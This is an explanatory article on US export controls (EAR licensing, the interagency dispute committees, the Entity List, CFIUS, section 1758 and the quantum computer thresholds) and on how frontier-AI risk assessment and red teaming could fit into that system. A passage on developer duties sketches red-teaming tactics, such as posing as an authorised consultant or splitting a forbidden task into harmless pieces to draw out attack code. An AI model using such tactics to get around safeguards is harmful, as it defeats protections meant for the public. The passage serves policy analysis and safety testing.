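# US export controls on AI and quantum computing, and how an interagency committee could set rules for risk assessment and red teaming

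## What export controls cover and what red teaming tests

Export controls require government permission before listed items, or items for listed uses or users, go to foreign countries or foreign persons. Congress has authorised the President to impose them for reasons of national security, foreign policy and the economy, according to *Export Controls* (2021), a Congressional Research Service briefing. The United States has several such systems. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the one relevant to computer chips, quantum computers and artificial intelligence (AI). Its rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), are based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA).

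Red teaming, which developed separately from export controls, is testing in which people or tools try to make a system behave harmfully or to defeat its protections. AI developers use it before they release a new model. Since 2024 the US government has moved towards combining red teaming with export controls, so that the agencies that decide who may receive sensitive technology would also judge whether an AI model is safe to release.

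### What the regulations reach

The EAR apply to commodities, software and technology. Technology includes blueprints, design plans and other technical information. Under *Part 730*, the introductory part of the EAR, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may control anything that warrants control and that no other agency exclusively controls. This includes purely civilian goods, although officials often speak of "dual-use" items, meaning those with both civil and military applications.

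The definition of "export" is just as broad. A firm exports when it ships goods abroad, when an employee carries a device abroad, when someone in another country downloads a file from its site, or when it sends equipment to its own foreign subsidiary. The controls still apply when an item moves from one foreign country to another. They also cover foreign-made goods that contain more than a set share of controlled US content or are the direct product of specified US technology.

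Only a relatively small percentage of exports need a licence application. Many items are not on the control list, some need a licence for only a few countries, and others fit an exception. Whether an export needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

### A polygraph on its way to Honduras

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Introduction to Commerce Department Export Controls*, a booklet for new exporters last revised in 2010, uses a polygraph (a lie detector) as an example to explain the steps in the export control system. Some details are out of date, but the order of the steps is still correct.

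The exporter first checks that the item falls to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rather than another agency, such as the State Department, which controls weapons. The exporter then classifies the item using BIS's Commerce Control List, which has ten categories, each with the same five product groups. Every entry has a five-character code, the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In the polygraph's code, 3A981, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment. The remaining digits indicate the reason for control. Under BIS's *Part 738*, numbers from 000 to 099 mean national security, while 980 to 989 cover crime control and short supply. For polygraphs, the reason is crime control. BIS's *Classify your item* explains that an exporter can get the code from the manufacturer, work it out alone or request an official ruling. An item that falls under the EAR but matches no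 entry is labelled EAR99 and usually needs no licence.

Whether an export needs a licence depends partly on the reason for control and the destination. The polygraph entry refers to "CC Column 1" of the Commerce Country Chart, a grid with countries down the side and reasons for control across the top. An X where the two meet means that the exporter needs a licence. In the booklet's example, Honduras has an X in that column, so a polygraph sent there needs a licence. Iceland has no X, so a polygraph sent there doesn't need one unless the buyer or the use gives cause for concern.

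The chart is only a rough guide to how much risk the United States sees in each country. The September 2025 version of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 738—Commerce Country Chart* marks China in twelve of its sixteen columns, Honduras in eleven, Iceland in four and the United Kingdom in one. US officials do not consider Honduras nearly as risky as China, but a mark means only that an exporter needs a license. Most of the difference in how the two countries are treated comes from how officials handle license applications and from further rules about particular buyers and uses.

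Even where there is an X, the exporter may not have to apply for a licence. BIS's licence exceptions allow exporters to ship without applying if the transaction meets stated conditions. *Part 738* gives a hypothetical example of a $10,000 shipment to Chad under an entry that lists two exceptions, one for shipments of up to $5,000 and one without that limit. The shipment exceeds the first exception's limit, so the exporter checks the conditions of the second. The polygraph entry in the booklet offered no exception of this kind, so a seller to Honduras would have had to apply unless the sale qualified for one of the general exceptions.

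BIS then examines the item, the destination, the end use and the reliability of each party. It often refers the file to the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. When the agencies disagree, committees of their representatives decide the case.

A licence application's chances depend on its review policy. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh the facts without initially favouring approval or denial. Under a presumption of approval, they grant the licence unless they find a reason to refuse. Under a presumption of denial, the applicant has to show why its case should be an exception, and under a policy of denial it has very little room to argue for approval. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 742* contains many of these policies. For equipment that could help make chemical or biological weapons, officials decide case by case whether the export would make a "material contribution"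 to such weapons, and refuse if it would. If the same equipment is going to Russia or Belarus, a policy of denial applies, with a few exceptions such as civil space cooperation. When several policies apply to one item, the application must pass all of them.

### Buyers, uses, letters and people

Even without an X for Iceland, an export there may still need a licence. End-use and end-user controls require one because of how an item will be used or who will use it, and they can apply to goods that are on no list. The classic forbidden uses are weapons of mass destruction and the missiles that carry them. Some of these rules restrict what US persons do, as well as what they ship, wherever they are.

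The best-known end-user control is the Entity List, a public list of parties whose presence in a transaction can trigger a licence requirement. Each entry states what the requirement covers, and this requirement applies in addition to any under the Country Chart. BIS's other lists include the Denied Persons List and the Unverified List. Exporters may not deal in items under the EAR with a party on the Denied Persons List. The Unverified List names firms on which BIS could not complete a check, and exporters have to treat a listing as a warning.

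Exporters cannot avoid these rules by ignoring the facts. The regulations define knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may infer that awareness from a person's wilful avoidance of the facts. *Guidance to Industry on BIS Actions Identifying Transaction Parties of Diversion Risk* (2024) includes this definition and also describes a less visible tool, the is-informed letter, in which BIS tells a single company or university that it needs a licence for specified items, destinations, recipients or activities. The letter is legally binding, and a company that ignores it faces the same administrative and criminal penalties as for any other breach. BIS also sends "red flag" letters, in which it warns a company about a suspicious customer but leaves the company to resolve the doubt.

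The letter also sets the review policy, which can range from case-by-case evaluation to a presumption of denial, as the law firm Venable (2024) notes. Letters appeal to the government because BIS can act quickly, without publishing a rule first. However, outsiders may never see the terms, and a competitor with a similar product is not bound by them. In June 2026 BIS used a letter to impose a licence requirement on two models of the AI developer Anthropic.

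Finally, an export can take place without anything leaving the country. If a chip company in Texas shows a controlled production process to an engineer whose most recent citizenship is Chinese, the law treats this as an export to China, known as a deemed export. A conversation or a look at the equipment can be enough. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024) limit deemed exports to technology and source code, and exclude object code, the form of a program that machines run. US permanent residents are exempt, as are certain people protected under immigration law, including refugees.

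BIS's policy is to approve such applications if there is no unacceptable risk of diversion and the employer accepts the conditions. Each application covers one person and includes a résumé with every gap explained, any military service, and a technology control plan that shows how the employer will keep the material from people without authorisation. The employer then reports once a year on the person's immigration and job status. These requirements strongly affect universities. *AI Export Controls*, an analysis by the policy institute American Action Forum, cites National Science Foundation figures for 2021 in which 83 percent of the doctorates that international students earned were in science and engineering.

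### The agencies and what each wants

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative*, Commerce licenses dual-use goods and some military items, State licenses munitions, and Treasury administers sanctions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Determine what is subject to the EAR* also lists the Department of Energy, which controls technology related to the production of special nuclear materials (the plutonium and enriched uranium used in reactors and bombs), and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which controls nuclear materials and equipment. Each agency's responsibilities influence what it looks for when it reviews another agency's cases.

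Commerce has the most conflicting goals. It has to protect national security without ruining the exporters it deals with every day, a balance that has troubled Congress and the executive branch for decades, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021). RPI, a technical university in New York State, publishes a table of agencies and their goals that lists economic objectives for Commerce but not for State or Treasury.

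Defense wants to know whether an item would strengthen a military that US forces might face. State considers allies, treaty commitments and human rights, and would be the most likely to ask how the Honduran police plan to use their polygraph. Energy considers nuclear risks, as illustrated by the review factors for nuclear-related goods. These include whether the item suits the stated use, whether the importing country accepts international inspection of its nuclear sites, and whether that country's own export controls would stop the item from being sent elsewhere. Treasury wants to ensure that no sanctioned person or embargoed country benefits. The intelligence agencies issue no licences, but they have information about buyers, such as which trading company is a front, and they want decisions to use it without revealing how they got it.

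A single sale can divide Commerce, State and Defense. If a friendly country with porous borders wants to buy a precision machine, Commerce may expect a European rival to take the order if the US refuses it, State may see the sale as a favour to a partner, and Defense may expect the machine to end up in another country within a year.

### Five duties for developers of frontier AI

Regulators want developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, to have duties before and after release, which a licence for a polygraph never involved. Suppose a company has trained a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software, a skill equally useful to defenders and intruders.

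The company would first have to carry out a pre-deployment risk assessment, a structured judgement of what harm the model could do, how likely that harm is and who could cause it. The company might ask two groups of computer science students to break into a practice network, one using the model and the other using only a search engine. It might also decide before the test how large a difference in success between the groups would lead it to hold back the release.

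Red teaming supplies much of the evidence for that judgement. A tester might pose as a security consultant with permission to attack a client's network, or split a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces, and record whether the model writes working attack code. The term covers two distinct jobs. One is to find the most that the model can do, often using a version without its usual refusals, and the other is to attack the finished product to see whether its protections hold. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but if testers find none, other testers might, or the same testers might with more time.

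Safeguards consist of training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and checking customers. The company could use a smaller model to monitor every exchange and cut it off when attack code appears. It could also limit access to the main model's full capabilities to security firms whose identity it has verified.

None of this helps if somebody steals the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained system. Whoever has a copy can run the model on other machines without the company's filters and can train away its refusals. This is the reason for a cybersecurity duty covering the weights. The company might require two employees to approve any access to the files. It might also limit how fast data can leave its servers, so that copying the weights would take long enough for somebody to notice.

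Monitoring begins when customers start using the model. Staff might notice a few dozen new accounts probing the same hospital software on one night. They could then close the accounts, warn the software's maker and repeat the earlier tests with the method they have just discovered. This works as long as the model runs on servers the company controls. Once a developer publishes the weights, it can see almost nothing of what users do with their own copies.

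### Who may have it and what it can do

Most of these duties have some counterpart in export licensing. When the Bureau of Industry and Security reviews an application for equipment with possible weapons uses, it considers the risk of diversion and whether the buyer can store the goods securely. This is a kind of risk assessment. Licence conditions limit misuse, as safeguards do. A technology control plan protects secrets inside a firm, and the annual report on a foreign employee is a modest form of monitoring. Red teaming has no close counterpart, because licensing officers rely on the control list's definition of an item, such as a polygraph, and do not test the item to discover what it might be capable of.

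The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers the great length of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) a strength. In the introductory part of the EAR, it argues that detailed technical parameters give exporters precise and objective criteria, while vaguer ones would leave them dependent on officials' interpretations. BIS officials would then have to rule on far more cases.

Under export controls, officials describe an item when they list it and then mainly decide who may have it. Red teaming tests what the item can do, regardless of who has it. Export controls fit AI models poorly because a technical description doesn't show what a model can do. Engineers can state its size or the amount of computation used to train it, but only testing can show whether it can break into a hospital network, and the answer may change when a user connects it to new tools or trains it further.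 The test results still don't settle who should receive the model, since they are the same whether the next customer is the hospital's security team or a ransomware gang. Testers also have no power to withhold the model. Licensing officers do, but they can refuse a customer without knowing much about what the model can do.

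## The committees that decide on export licences and end users

The committees that settle disputes between agencies over export licences work under rules that date from December 1995. The Export Administration Act, the previous statute on dual-use exports, had expired in August 1994. President Bill Clinton used emergency powers to keep the controls in force, as he explained in a message that the U.S. House of Representatives printed as *Revisions to the Export Control Regulations* (1995). His Executive Order 12981, *Administration of Export Controls* (1995), let State, Defense and Energy review any licence application submitted to Commerce and appeal against Commerce's decisions, ultimately to the President.

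BIS's *Part 750* now sets out the procedure. ECRA codified the order's time limits in 2018, according to *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey of technology exporters by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. A separate committee decides which foreign parties go on the Entity List, and another reviews foreign investment. Each of these committees is a possible model for one on AI.

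### From the application to the President

After BIS registers an application, it has nine days to check the classification, ask for anything missing, and either decide the case itself or refer it to the other agencies. Agencies can tell BIS in advance that they don't need to see certain routine types of application.

Each reviewing agency has 30 days to recommend approval, with or without conditions, or denial. If an agency misses the deadline, BIS treats it as having no objection. An agency that recommends denial must give its reasons and cite the statute and regulation behind them. State chairs specialist groups that discuss cases involving missiles, nuclear goods, chemical and biological weapons or remote-sensing satellites.

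Conflicting recommendations go to the Operating Committee. Commerce, State, Defense and Energy are its full members, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Central Intelligence Agency send non-voting representatives. The Secretary of Commerce appoints the chair. Under Part 750, the chair considers the members' recommendations, hears the applicant if it wants to appear in person, and decides alone, without a vote, within 14 days.

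An agency that objects has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, made up of assistant secretaries from the same four departments. This committee decides by majority vote within 11 days. A dissenting agency then has five days to appeal to the Export Administration Review Board, where the cabinet secretaries vote, again within 11 days. An agency that dissents there has five days to appeal to the President. Commerce chairs both bodies but has only one vote in each. Four votes can split evenly, and neither the 1995 order nor Part 750 contains a rule for breaking a tie.

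Suppose the disputed sale is a precision milling machine for a friendly country with porous borders, and BIS registers the US manufacturer's application on 2 March 2026. Defense recommends denial, while the other three departments favour the sale. If everyone uses all the time allowed and Defense never gives way, the case runs like this:

| Latest date | Step | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March | Referral to the other agencies | BIS |
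| 10 April | Recommendations | Each agency separately |
| 24 April | Operating Committee decision | The chair alone |
| 29 April | First appeal | A Senate-confirmed Defense official |
| 10 May | Advisory Committee decision | Assistant secretaries, by majority |
| 15 May | Second appeal | The Secretary of Defense |
| 26 May | Review Board decision | Cabinet secretaries, by majority |
| 31 May | Appeal to the President | The Secretary of Defense |

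The last date is 90 days after registration, by which time an application must be resolved or referred to the President, who has no deadline for deciding.

The case could take longer, because some delays do not count towards the 90 days. If Defense asks how the buyer will guard the machine and the manufacturer takes three weeks to answer, the final date moves to 21 June. Checks on the buyer through government channels and requests for assurances from the buyer's government can also pause the 90-day count.

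If the decision is a denial, BIS has five days to notify the manufacturer. It must give the legal basis and, as far as secrecy permits, the considerations behind the decision and any changes that might make the application acceptable. The manufacturer has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS reverses the decision, the denial becomes final on the 45th day after the notice, and the manufacturer then has 45 days to appeal within the Commerce Department.

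Who must sign at each stage matters as much as the dates in the table. Defense staff can recommend a denial on their own, but the second appeal needs a letter from the Secretary, who may not want to quarrel with a cabinet colleague over a licence for one milling machine. This requirement keeps minor disputes away from the cabinet, but it also means that Commerce wins many disputes that senior officials have no time to pursue.

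The other agencies also need a decision before they can appeal, so they can do little if Commerce leaves an application undecided. A cabinet member, but not the exporter, can ask for a case that raises major policy questions to go to the Review Board, which then makes a recommendation to the Secretary of Commerce.

### Adding and removing names on the Entity List

The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the Entity List. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, Commerce chairs the committee, and the other members are State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. The committee adds a name by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove or modify an entry. Any member can propose a change, and the committee reviews the list every year, according to BIS's answers to exporters' questions.

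When four members vote, three can add a company to the list over Commerce's objection, but all four must agree to remove it. BIS set out the right to request removal in a 2008 rule, which also widened the grounds for listing. A member that disagrees with a decision can escalate it to the higher bodies that hear licence disputes. A listed company cannot use the appeal procedure open to licence applicants, according to the regulation as republished on the trade site CustomsMobile.

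The committee also manages a list of validated end-users, which are trusted foreign firms that may receive specified items without a licence for each shipment. BIS's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748* reverses the voting rule, requiring a unanimous vote to admit a firm and a majority vote to remove one. The members have 30 days to decide once the application is complete, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the procedure. On both lists, a single agency can therefore block a relaxation but not a restriction.

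These rules prevent Commerce from removing a company from the list by itself, but the effect of a listing depends on the licences that agencies later grant for sales to the company. Through the ordinary licensing process, officials can make the same listing nearly harmless or close to a ban. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 counts more than 2,100 licences for sales to listed companies under the Biden administration, most of them for the Chinese firms Huawei and SMIC. BIS granted 16 such licences from April to December 2025. The periods differ greatly in length, and BIS chose the comparison to flatter its current leadership, but the gap is still large.

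H.R. 7151, a 2024 House bill, proposed to write the committee's voting rules into statute, with one vote for each member. Under the bill, a majority of the members who had voted to list a company could have agreed on a different licensing policy for it. The voting rules are currently set by regulation, which the executive branch can change without Congress.

### How CFIUS reviews foreign investment

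The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) examines foreign purchases of US businesses, along with some smaller investments and property deals, for risks to national security. Its powers come from section 721 of the Defense Production Act, which Congress last overhauled in 2018. The Treasury chairs the committee, and the other voting members are Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice, State, the US Trade Representative and the White House science office. The Director of National Intelligence supplies an analysis of the threat but has no vote. For each case, the Treasury picks another agency with relevant expertise to co-lead the work. Defense, for example, would normally co-lead on the sale of a missile parts maker.

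CFIUS has 45 days for a review and up to 45 more for an investigation, which it can extend by 15 days in extraordinary circumstances. The President then has 15 days to decide. The process can take at most 120 days, although companies that run out of time often withdraw and resubmit their filing, which restarts the count.

Members try to reach consensus, and if they cannot agree, the case goes to the President. This happened with Nippon Steel's bid for U.S. Steel. The committee reported in December 2024 that it was divided, and President Biden blocked the deal in January 2025. President Trump ordered the committee to review the bid again that April, and in June he let the purchase go ahead on condition that the companies sign a national security agreement.

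Such agreements are the feature of CFIUS that differs most from export licensing. The committee can negotiate or impose conditions to reduce a risk, instead of simply approving or blocking a deal. A company might have to appoint a government-approved security officer, keep foreign owners away from customer data and pay for an outside auditor. A lead agency then checks compliance through reports and site visits for as long as the agreement lasts. In 2024 CFIUS disclosed a $60 million penalty against the phone company T-Mobile for breaching its agreement. T-Mobile had failed to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data and had been slow to report it.

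Export licences also carry conditions, but BIS has to check compliance abroad. Its annual report says it completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025. Only 54 took place before the goods left the United States, and the rest were visits to items that had already arrived. A CFIUS agreement, by contrast, usually concerns a business on US soil, where officials can inspect servers and interview staff without a foreign government's permission.

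### What a court can review

ECRA exempts export control functions from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on court review, which let a company that loses before most federal agencies sue and argue that the decision was arbitrary or that the agency ignored evidence. It also exempts them from the Act's requirement to consult the public before making rules. The 1995 order creates no right enforceable in court, so an exporter whose application passes day 90 cannot use it to force a decision.

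A company can still go to court, but only by claiming that the government violated the Constitution or that officials went beyond anything the statute allows. The second claim rarely succeeds. In 2020 the End-User Review Committee listed Changji Esquel, a textile company in China's Xinjiang region, over alleged forced labour. The company sued, arguing that ECRA did not permit listings on human rights grounds. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the listing because the company was unlikely to prove a clear departure from the statute, as such a claim requires. People whom BIS wants to fine are better protected, since they have a right to a formal hearing first.

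The law on CFIUS similarly bars courts from reviewing the President's decision to block a deal. But in 2014 the same appeals court ruled for Ralls, a Chinese-owned company that President Obama had ordered to give up wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The judges did not review his security judgement, but they held that Ralls should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to answer it. A court may therefore require fair procedure even when it cannot review the outcome, at least when the government takes away property that a company already holds, though an applicant for a new licence has a weaker claim.

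With so little court review, the main check on Commerce is the other agencies.

### Longer waits, mostly from inside Commerce

BIS took an average of 38 days to process a licence application in fiscal 2023 and 62 days in calendar year 2025. A July 2026 letter to the head of BIS, on the website of the Senate Banking Committee (2026), calls this a stark increase. BIS's annual report compares the 62 days with the 90-day limit and the 2024 average of 60 days. These figures suggest that most of the increase came before the Trump administration took office in January 2025.

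The average is an incomplete measure, however, because it excludes pending applications, even one that has waited for 18 months. BIS also processed fewer applications in 2025 (about 30,500) than in 2023 (nearly 38,000).

Exporters describe much longer waits. In the US-China Business Council's survey of its members, *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), some companies reported applications pending for one to two years. Most said that comparable licences had taken one to three months before the current administration. This evidence is limited because the council lobbies for companies that sell to China and, according to WXXI News' *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags* (2026), only 31 firms took part. The CSIS survey also found waits far above the 2023 average, but many of its responses concerned exports related to semiconductors,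 which officials examine more closely than most goods.

Disputes between agencies do not seem to be the main cause of the delays. *BIS Bombarded With Questions Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* (2025) cites an industry association as saying that licensing officers put some applications on "hold" in February 2025 while the acting head of BIS reviewed policy. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reports that officers had instructions to suspend all processing and that the pause lasted for months. Under Part 750, a policy review does not stop the clock on an application.

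One current and two former BIS employees later told NPR that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, was screening every application himself for fear of a wrong decision. In the council's survey, only 30 percent of companies thought that BIS largely or moderately kept to its procedures and timelines, while 47 percent thought the other agencies did.

A shortage of licensing staff goes back further. In June 2025, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Commerce Should Improve Workforce Planning and Information Sharing* that the number of processed applications rose by 53 percent between 2013 and 2023. The part of BIS that handles licensing had 217 funded positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024.

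### Does the right to appeal restrain Commerce?

Critics expect Commerce to approve sales it should refuse, because it both promotes trade and polices it. Defenders of the system have a reply that is good on paper, which is that Defense, State and Energy see the applications and can escalate any decision they dislike. Commerce has one of the four votes on the higher committees, so it cannot win there without support.

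The GAO audit points to a weakness in the dispute procedure. An agency can only escalate a problem it knows about, and BIS controls much of the information. BIS keeps reports on the reliability of foreign buyers on a classified website that few people at Defense and Energy can access. Energy officials told the auditors that they sometimes did not know such a report existed. Some agencies recommended denial simply to start the dispute procedure, because BIS shares more information at that stage, so some of the recorded disagreement reflects attempts to get information.

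Defense officials also identified seven licences from which BIS, when writing them, had removed conditions that Defense had won in the Operating Committee. BIS acknowledged five removals. It said that three of the conditions repeated the exporter's own assurances and that the other two dealt with items or uses outside the application. This may well be true, and seven licences are few among tens of thousands, but Defense discovered the changes by accident, while looking up precedents for new cases. Commerce accepted GAO's recommendation to consult the other agencies before changing their conditions.

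It is hard to know how often agencies escalate cases or how often they win. ECRA requires BIS to report licence processing times to Congress by 31 December each year (CustomsMobile, *Annual report to Congress*), but Transport Topics noted in April 2026 that the reports for 2024 and 2025 had not yet appeared. The 2025 report, published later, gave average processing times but not the number of escalated cases.

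The committees appear to have kept working. GAO described the dispute procedure as it stood in April 2025, and in August 2026 BIS still had a web page, *Operating Committee (OC)*, that presented the committee as the first step in a dispute. On that page, BIS promises a decision "on average within 14 days", which is looser than the regulation's fixed limit. The evidence is clearer for the End-User Review Committee, because BIS published additions to the Entity List in March and September 2025. BIS added 142 names that year, compared with 465 in 2023. Timura and Toussaint (2026), in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up*, also noted the sharp fall. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) found BIS relatively inactive for most of the period up to June 2026, with signs of more rules to come.

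The best-documented recent dispute is over the H200, a powerful AI chip that Nvidia wanted to sell to China. In January 2026 Commerce eased its restrictions on the chip but sent licence applications to State, Defense and Energy for review. By February Commerce had finished its own analysis, but State was still pressing for tougher conditions, according to Asia Financial's *Nvidia AI Chip Sales to China Delayed Again on Security Review*, which relayed a Financial Times report. State was evidently able to slow Commerce down, and Chinese customers held back their orders in the meantime.

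Commerce later approved licences, but Kessler told Congress in July that very few chips had reached China, according to Quaggin's (2026) *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. In November, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three people with knowledge of the matter who said Kessler had pressed staff to speed up the approvals. According to Stanciuc's (2026) summary, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, he sometimes did so over other agencies' objections. Licence files are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether those agencies appealed and lost or decided not to appeal.

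If both accounts of Kessler are right, routine applications waited for his attention while he hurried a contested one through. This suggests that one official had a great deal of influence over which cases moved forward, and the appeal procedure does little to limit that influence. It doesn't fit the simple complaint that Commerce favours trade, since many exporters would have welcomed a faster answer.

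An appeal to the President may not settle a dispute either. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said that President Trump had approved action on such sales three times and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had stalled it. That dispute was about new restrictions rather than a single licence, but Commerce issues both the rules and the licences, so an agency that persuades the President still needs Commerce to act.

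## Listing emerging technologies from 2018, with quantum computers as the example

The licensing committees mostly deal with items already on the Commerce Control List. Before a new technology is listed, somebody has to decide that it matters to national security and describe it precisely enough for exporters to recognise it. Congress created a process for this in section 1758 of ECRA, which became law in August 2018. The section was part of a wider reform of CFIUS, according to *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018), an analysis by the law firm Akin Gump. In September 2024 BIS listed quantum computers, using two measurable properties to decide which machines need a licence.

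### How section 1758 works

Section 1758 (50 U.S.C. 4817) requires the President to establish a "regular, ongoing interagency process" to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and that existing controls do not cover. Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies take part. The section defines neither term. Roughly, an emerging technology is still being developed, while a foundational one is established and many other products depend on it.

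The agencies use public and classified information, what CFIUS has learned from its cases, and advice from a committee of outside experts. These experts also try to identify technologies that could develop over the next five or ten years.

The agencies must then consider how far foreign countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and how well they would stop it from spreading. If firms in Japan and the Netherlands already sell an equivalent product, American firms may lose customers because of a US licence requirement, even though buyers can still get the product elsewhere. The process must include a period for public comment.

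Commerce sets the controls and may coordinate with Defense, State and other agencies on how strict they should be. At a minimum, it must require a licence for exports to countries under a US embargo, including arms embargoes such as the one on China. Commerce can also impose interim controls, for example by is-informed letter, as BIS did under section 1758 with Anthropic in June 2026. Licence applications for newly controlled items go through the committees set up by the 1995 order.

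The State Department must also propose each technology to the relevant multilateral regime, a group of supplier countries that agree on a common control list. If the regime has not added the technology after three years, the agency in charge may decide whether the United States should continue to control it alone.

An agency that loses a licence dispute can take it to the President within weeks. Section 1758 has no comparable procedure for listing a technology. It sets no deadline or voting rule, and an agency whose proposal the others ignore has no decision to appeal. The main pressure on the agencies comes from reports that Commerce must send to Congress and CFIUS at least every 180 days.

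### Fourteen broad categories

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began by asking the public for help. Its November notice, *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018), listed fourteen categories that might include technologies worth controlling. The AI category included neural networks, computer vision, natural language processing, AI chips and game playing. The quantum category included computing, encryption and sensing. Other categories ranged from hypersonic flight to brain-computer interfaces. The categories largely matched those in a 2018 report on China from the Pentagon's innovation unit, according to Crowell & Moring's *Identifying and defining emerging technologies subject to control for export* (2018).

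The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked how it should define an emerging technology, how mature a technology should be before controls apply, and how controls would affect US technological leadership. It said it did not want to extend its authority to fundamental research, which the Export Administration Regulations do not control. The public originally had 30 days to comment, but BIS extended the deadline.

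Few general controls followed. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export controls on emerging and foundational technologies still not in place* reports that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, complained that Commerce had asked for comments on both emerging and foundational technologies but had still not implemented the 2018 law.

One likely reason for the delay is that the 2018 notice listed research fields, whereas exporters need to know whether a particular product requires a licence. Natural language processing, for example, includes both software that sorts intercepted military messages and phone autocorrect. To control one without the other, BIS would have needed a technical difference that exporters could check. BIS had also said it wanted effective controls that would not harm US leadership, which is difficult in fields where researchers around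 the world publish their methods. Section 1758 set no deadline, so the agencies could leave these problems unsolved.

### Counting qubits and errors

Quantum computers were easier to describe. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) added eighteen ECCNs, eleven of them wholly or partly for quantum items and the rest mainly for chipmaking and metal 3D printing. This interim final rule took effect on 6 September 2024, the day BIS published it, and the public had until 5 November to comment. BIS said the national security reasons for the controls justified acting immediately, and relied on ECRA's exemption from the usual requirement to consult first.

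The main quantum entry is 4A906, which covers the computers themselves. An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each either 0 or 1, while a quantum computer uses qubits, which can be in a combination of both states. This allows it to solve certain problems much faster, possibly including the mathematical problems behind the encryption that protects online banking and private messages. Quantum computers powerful enough to break this encryption are still years away, according to SC Media's *Trump signs executive order to accelerate US quantum computing strategy*.

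Qubits are fragile, so a machine's usefulness depends on more than how many it has. BIS also considers how often the machine makes an error in a controlled-NOT (C-NOT) gate, a basic operation that flips one qubit if another is 1. If a machine gets one C-NOT in 1,000 wrong and the errors are independent, a calculation with 1,000 of these operations has about a 37 percent chance of finishing without an error. At one error in 10,000, the chance rises to about 90 percent.

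A machine needs a licence under 4A906 if its C-NOT error rate is at or below the limit for its number of qubits:

| Number of qubits | Highest error rate that requires a licence |
|---|---|
| 34 to 99 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 to 199 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 200 to 349 | 2 in 1,000 |
| 350 to 499 | 3 in 1,000 |
| 500 to 699 | 4 in 1,000 |
| 700 to 1,099 | 5 in 1,000 |
| 1,100 to 1,999 | 6 in 1,000 |
| 2,000 or more | Any error rate |

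The limits loosen as the number of qubits rises because larger machines can tolerate more errors. They can use error correction, which combines many physical qubits into one more reliable "logical" qubit. BIS concluded that the tolerable error rate levels off at about 1 in 100 for machines with around 2,000 qubits. It argued that qubit count and error rate together are a better measure of how advanced a machine is than either alone.

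The number in the table refers to physical qubits, before any error correction. To count, a qubit must work to the machine's specifications, and the operator must be able to set it, use it in calculations and read the result. The machine must also be able to perform a two-qubit operation between any pair of these qubits, directly or indirectly. A machine advertised as having 110 qubits, 15 of which are faulty, therefore counts as a 95-qubit machine under the rule. The entry excludes quantum annealers, which work on a different principle.

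### Two hypothetical machines

If a company in Colorado makes a quantum computer with 120 working qubits and a C-NOT error rate of 8 in 10,000, 4A906 applies. The error rate is below the limit of 10 in 10,000 for machines with 100 to 199 qubits.

A competitor's machine has 90 qubits and an error rate of 5 in 10,000. It is more accurate than the first machine, but 4A906 doesn't cover it because the limit for its size is 1 in 10,000. If the competitor adds ten qubits and keeps the error rate the same, the machine moves into the next size band and 4A906 covers it.

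A laboratory that buys the 90-qubit machine might still need controlled equipment to run it. Many quantum computers only work near absolute zero, and entry 3A904 covers cooling systems that provide at least 600 microwatts of cooling power at or below 0.1 kelvin for more than 48 hours, according to EMSNow's *BIS Imposes New Export Controls on Quantum, Semiconductor and Additive Manufacturing Technologies*. Other entries cover chips that operate at or below 4.5 kelvin, amplifiers for very weak signals, equipment for testing qubit chips at low temperatures, and specially purified silicon and germanium.

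Entry 4A906 also covers qubit chips, control components and measurement devices specially designed for a controlled quantum computer, so the Colorado company can't avoid the rule by shipping its machine in pieces. Separate entries apply to related software and technology.

### A licence for every country, with an exception for some

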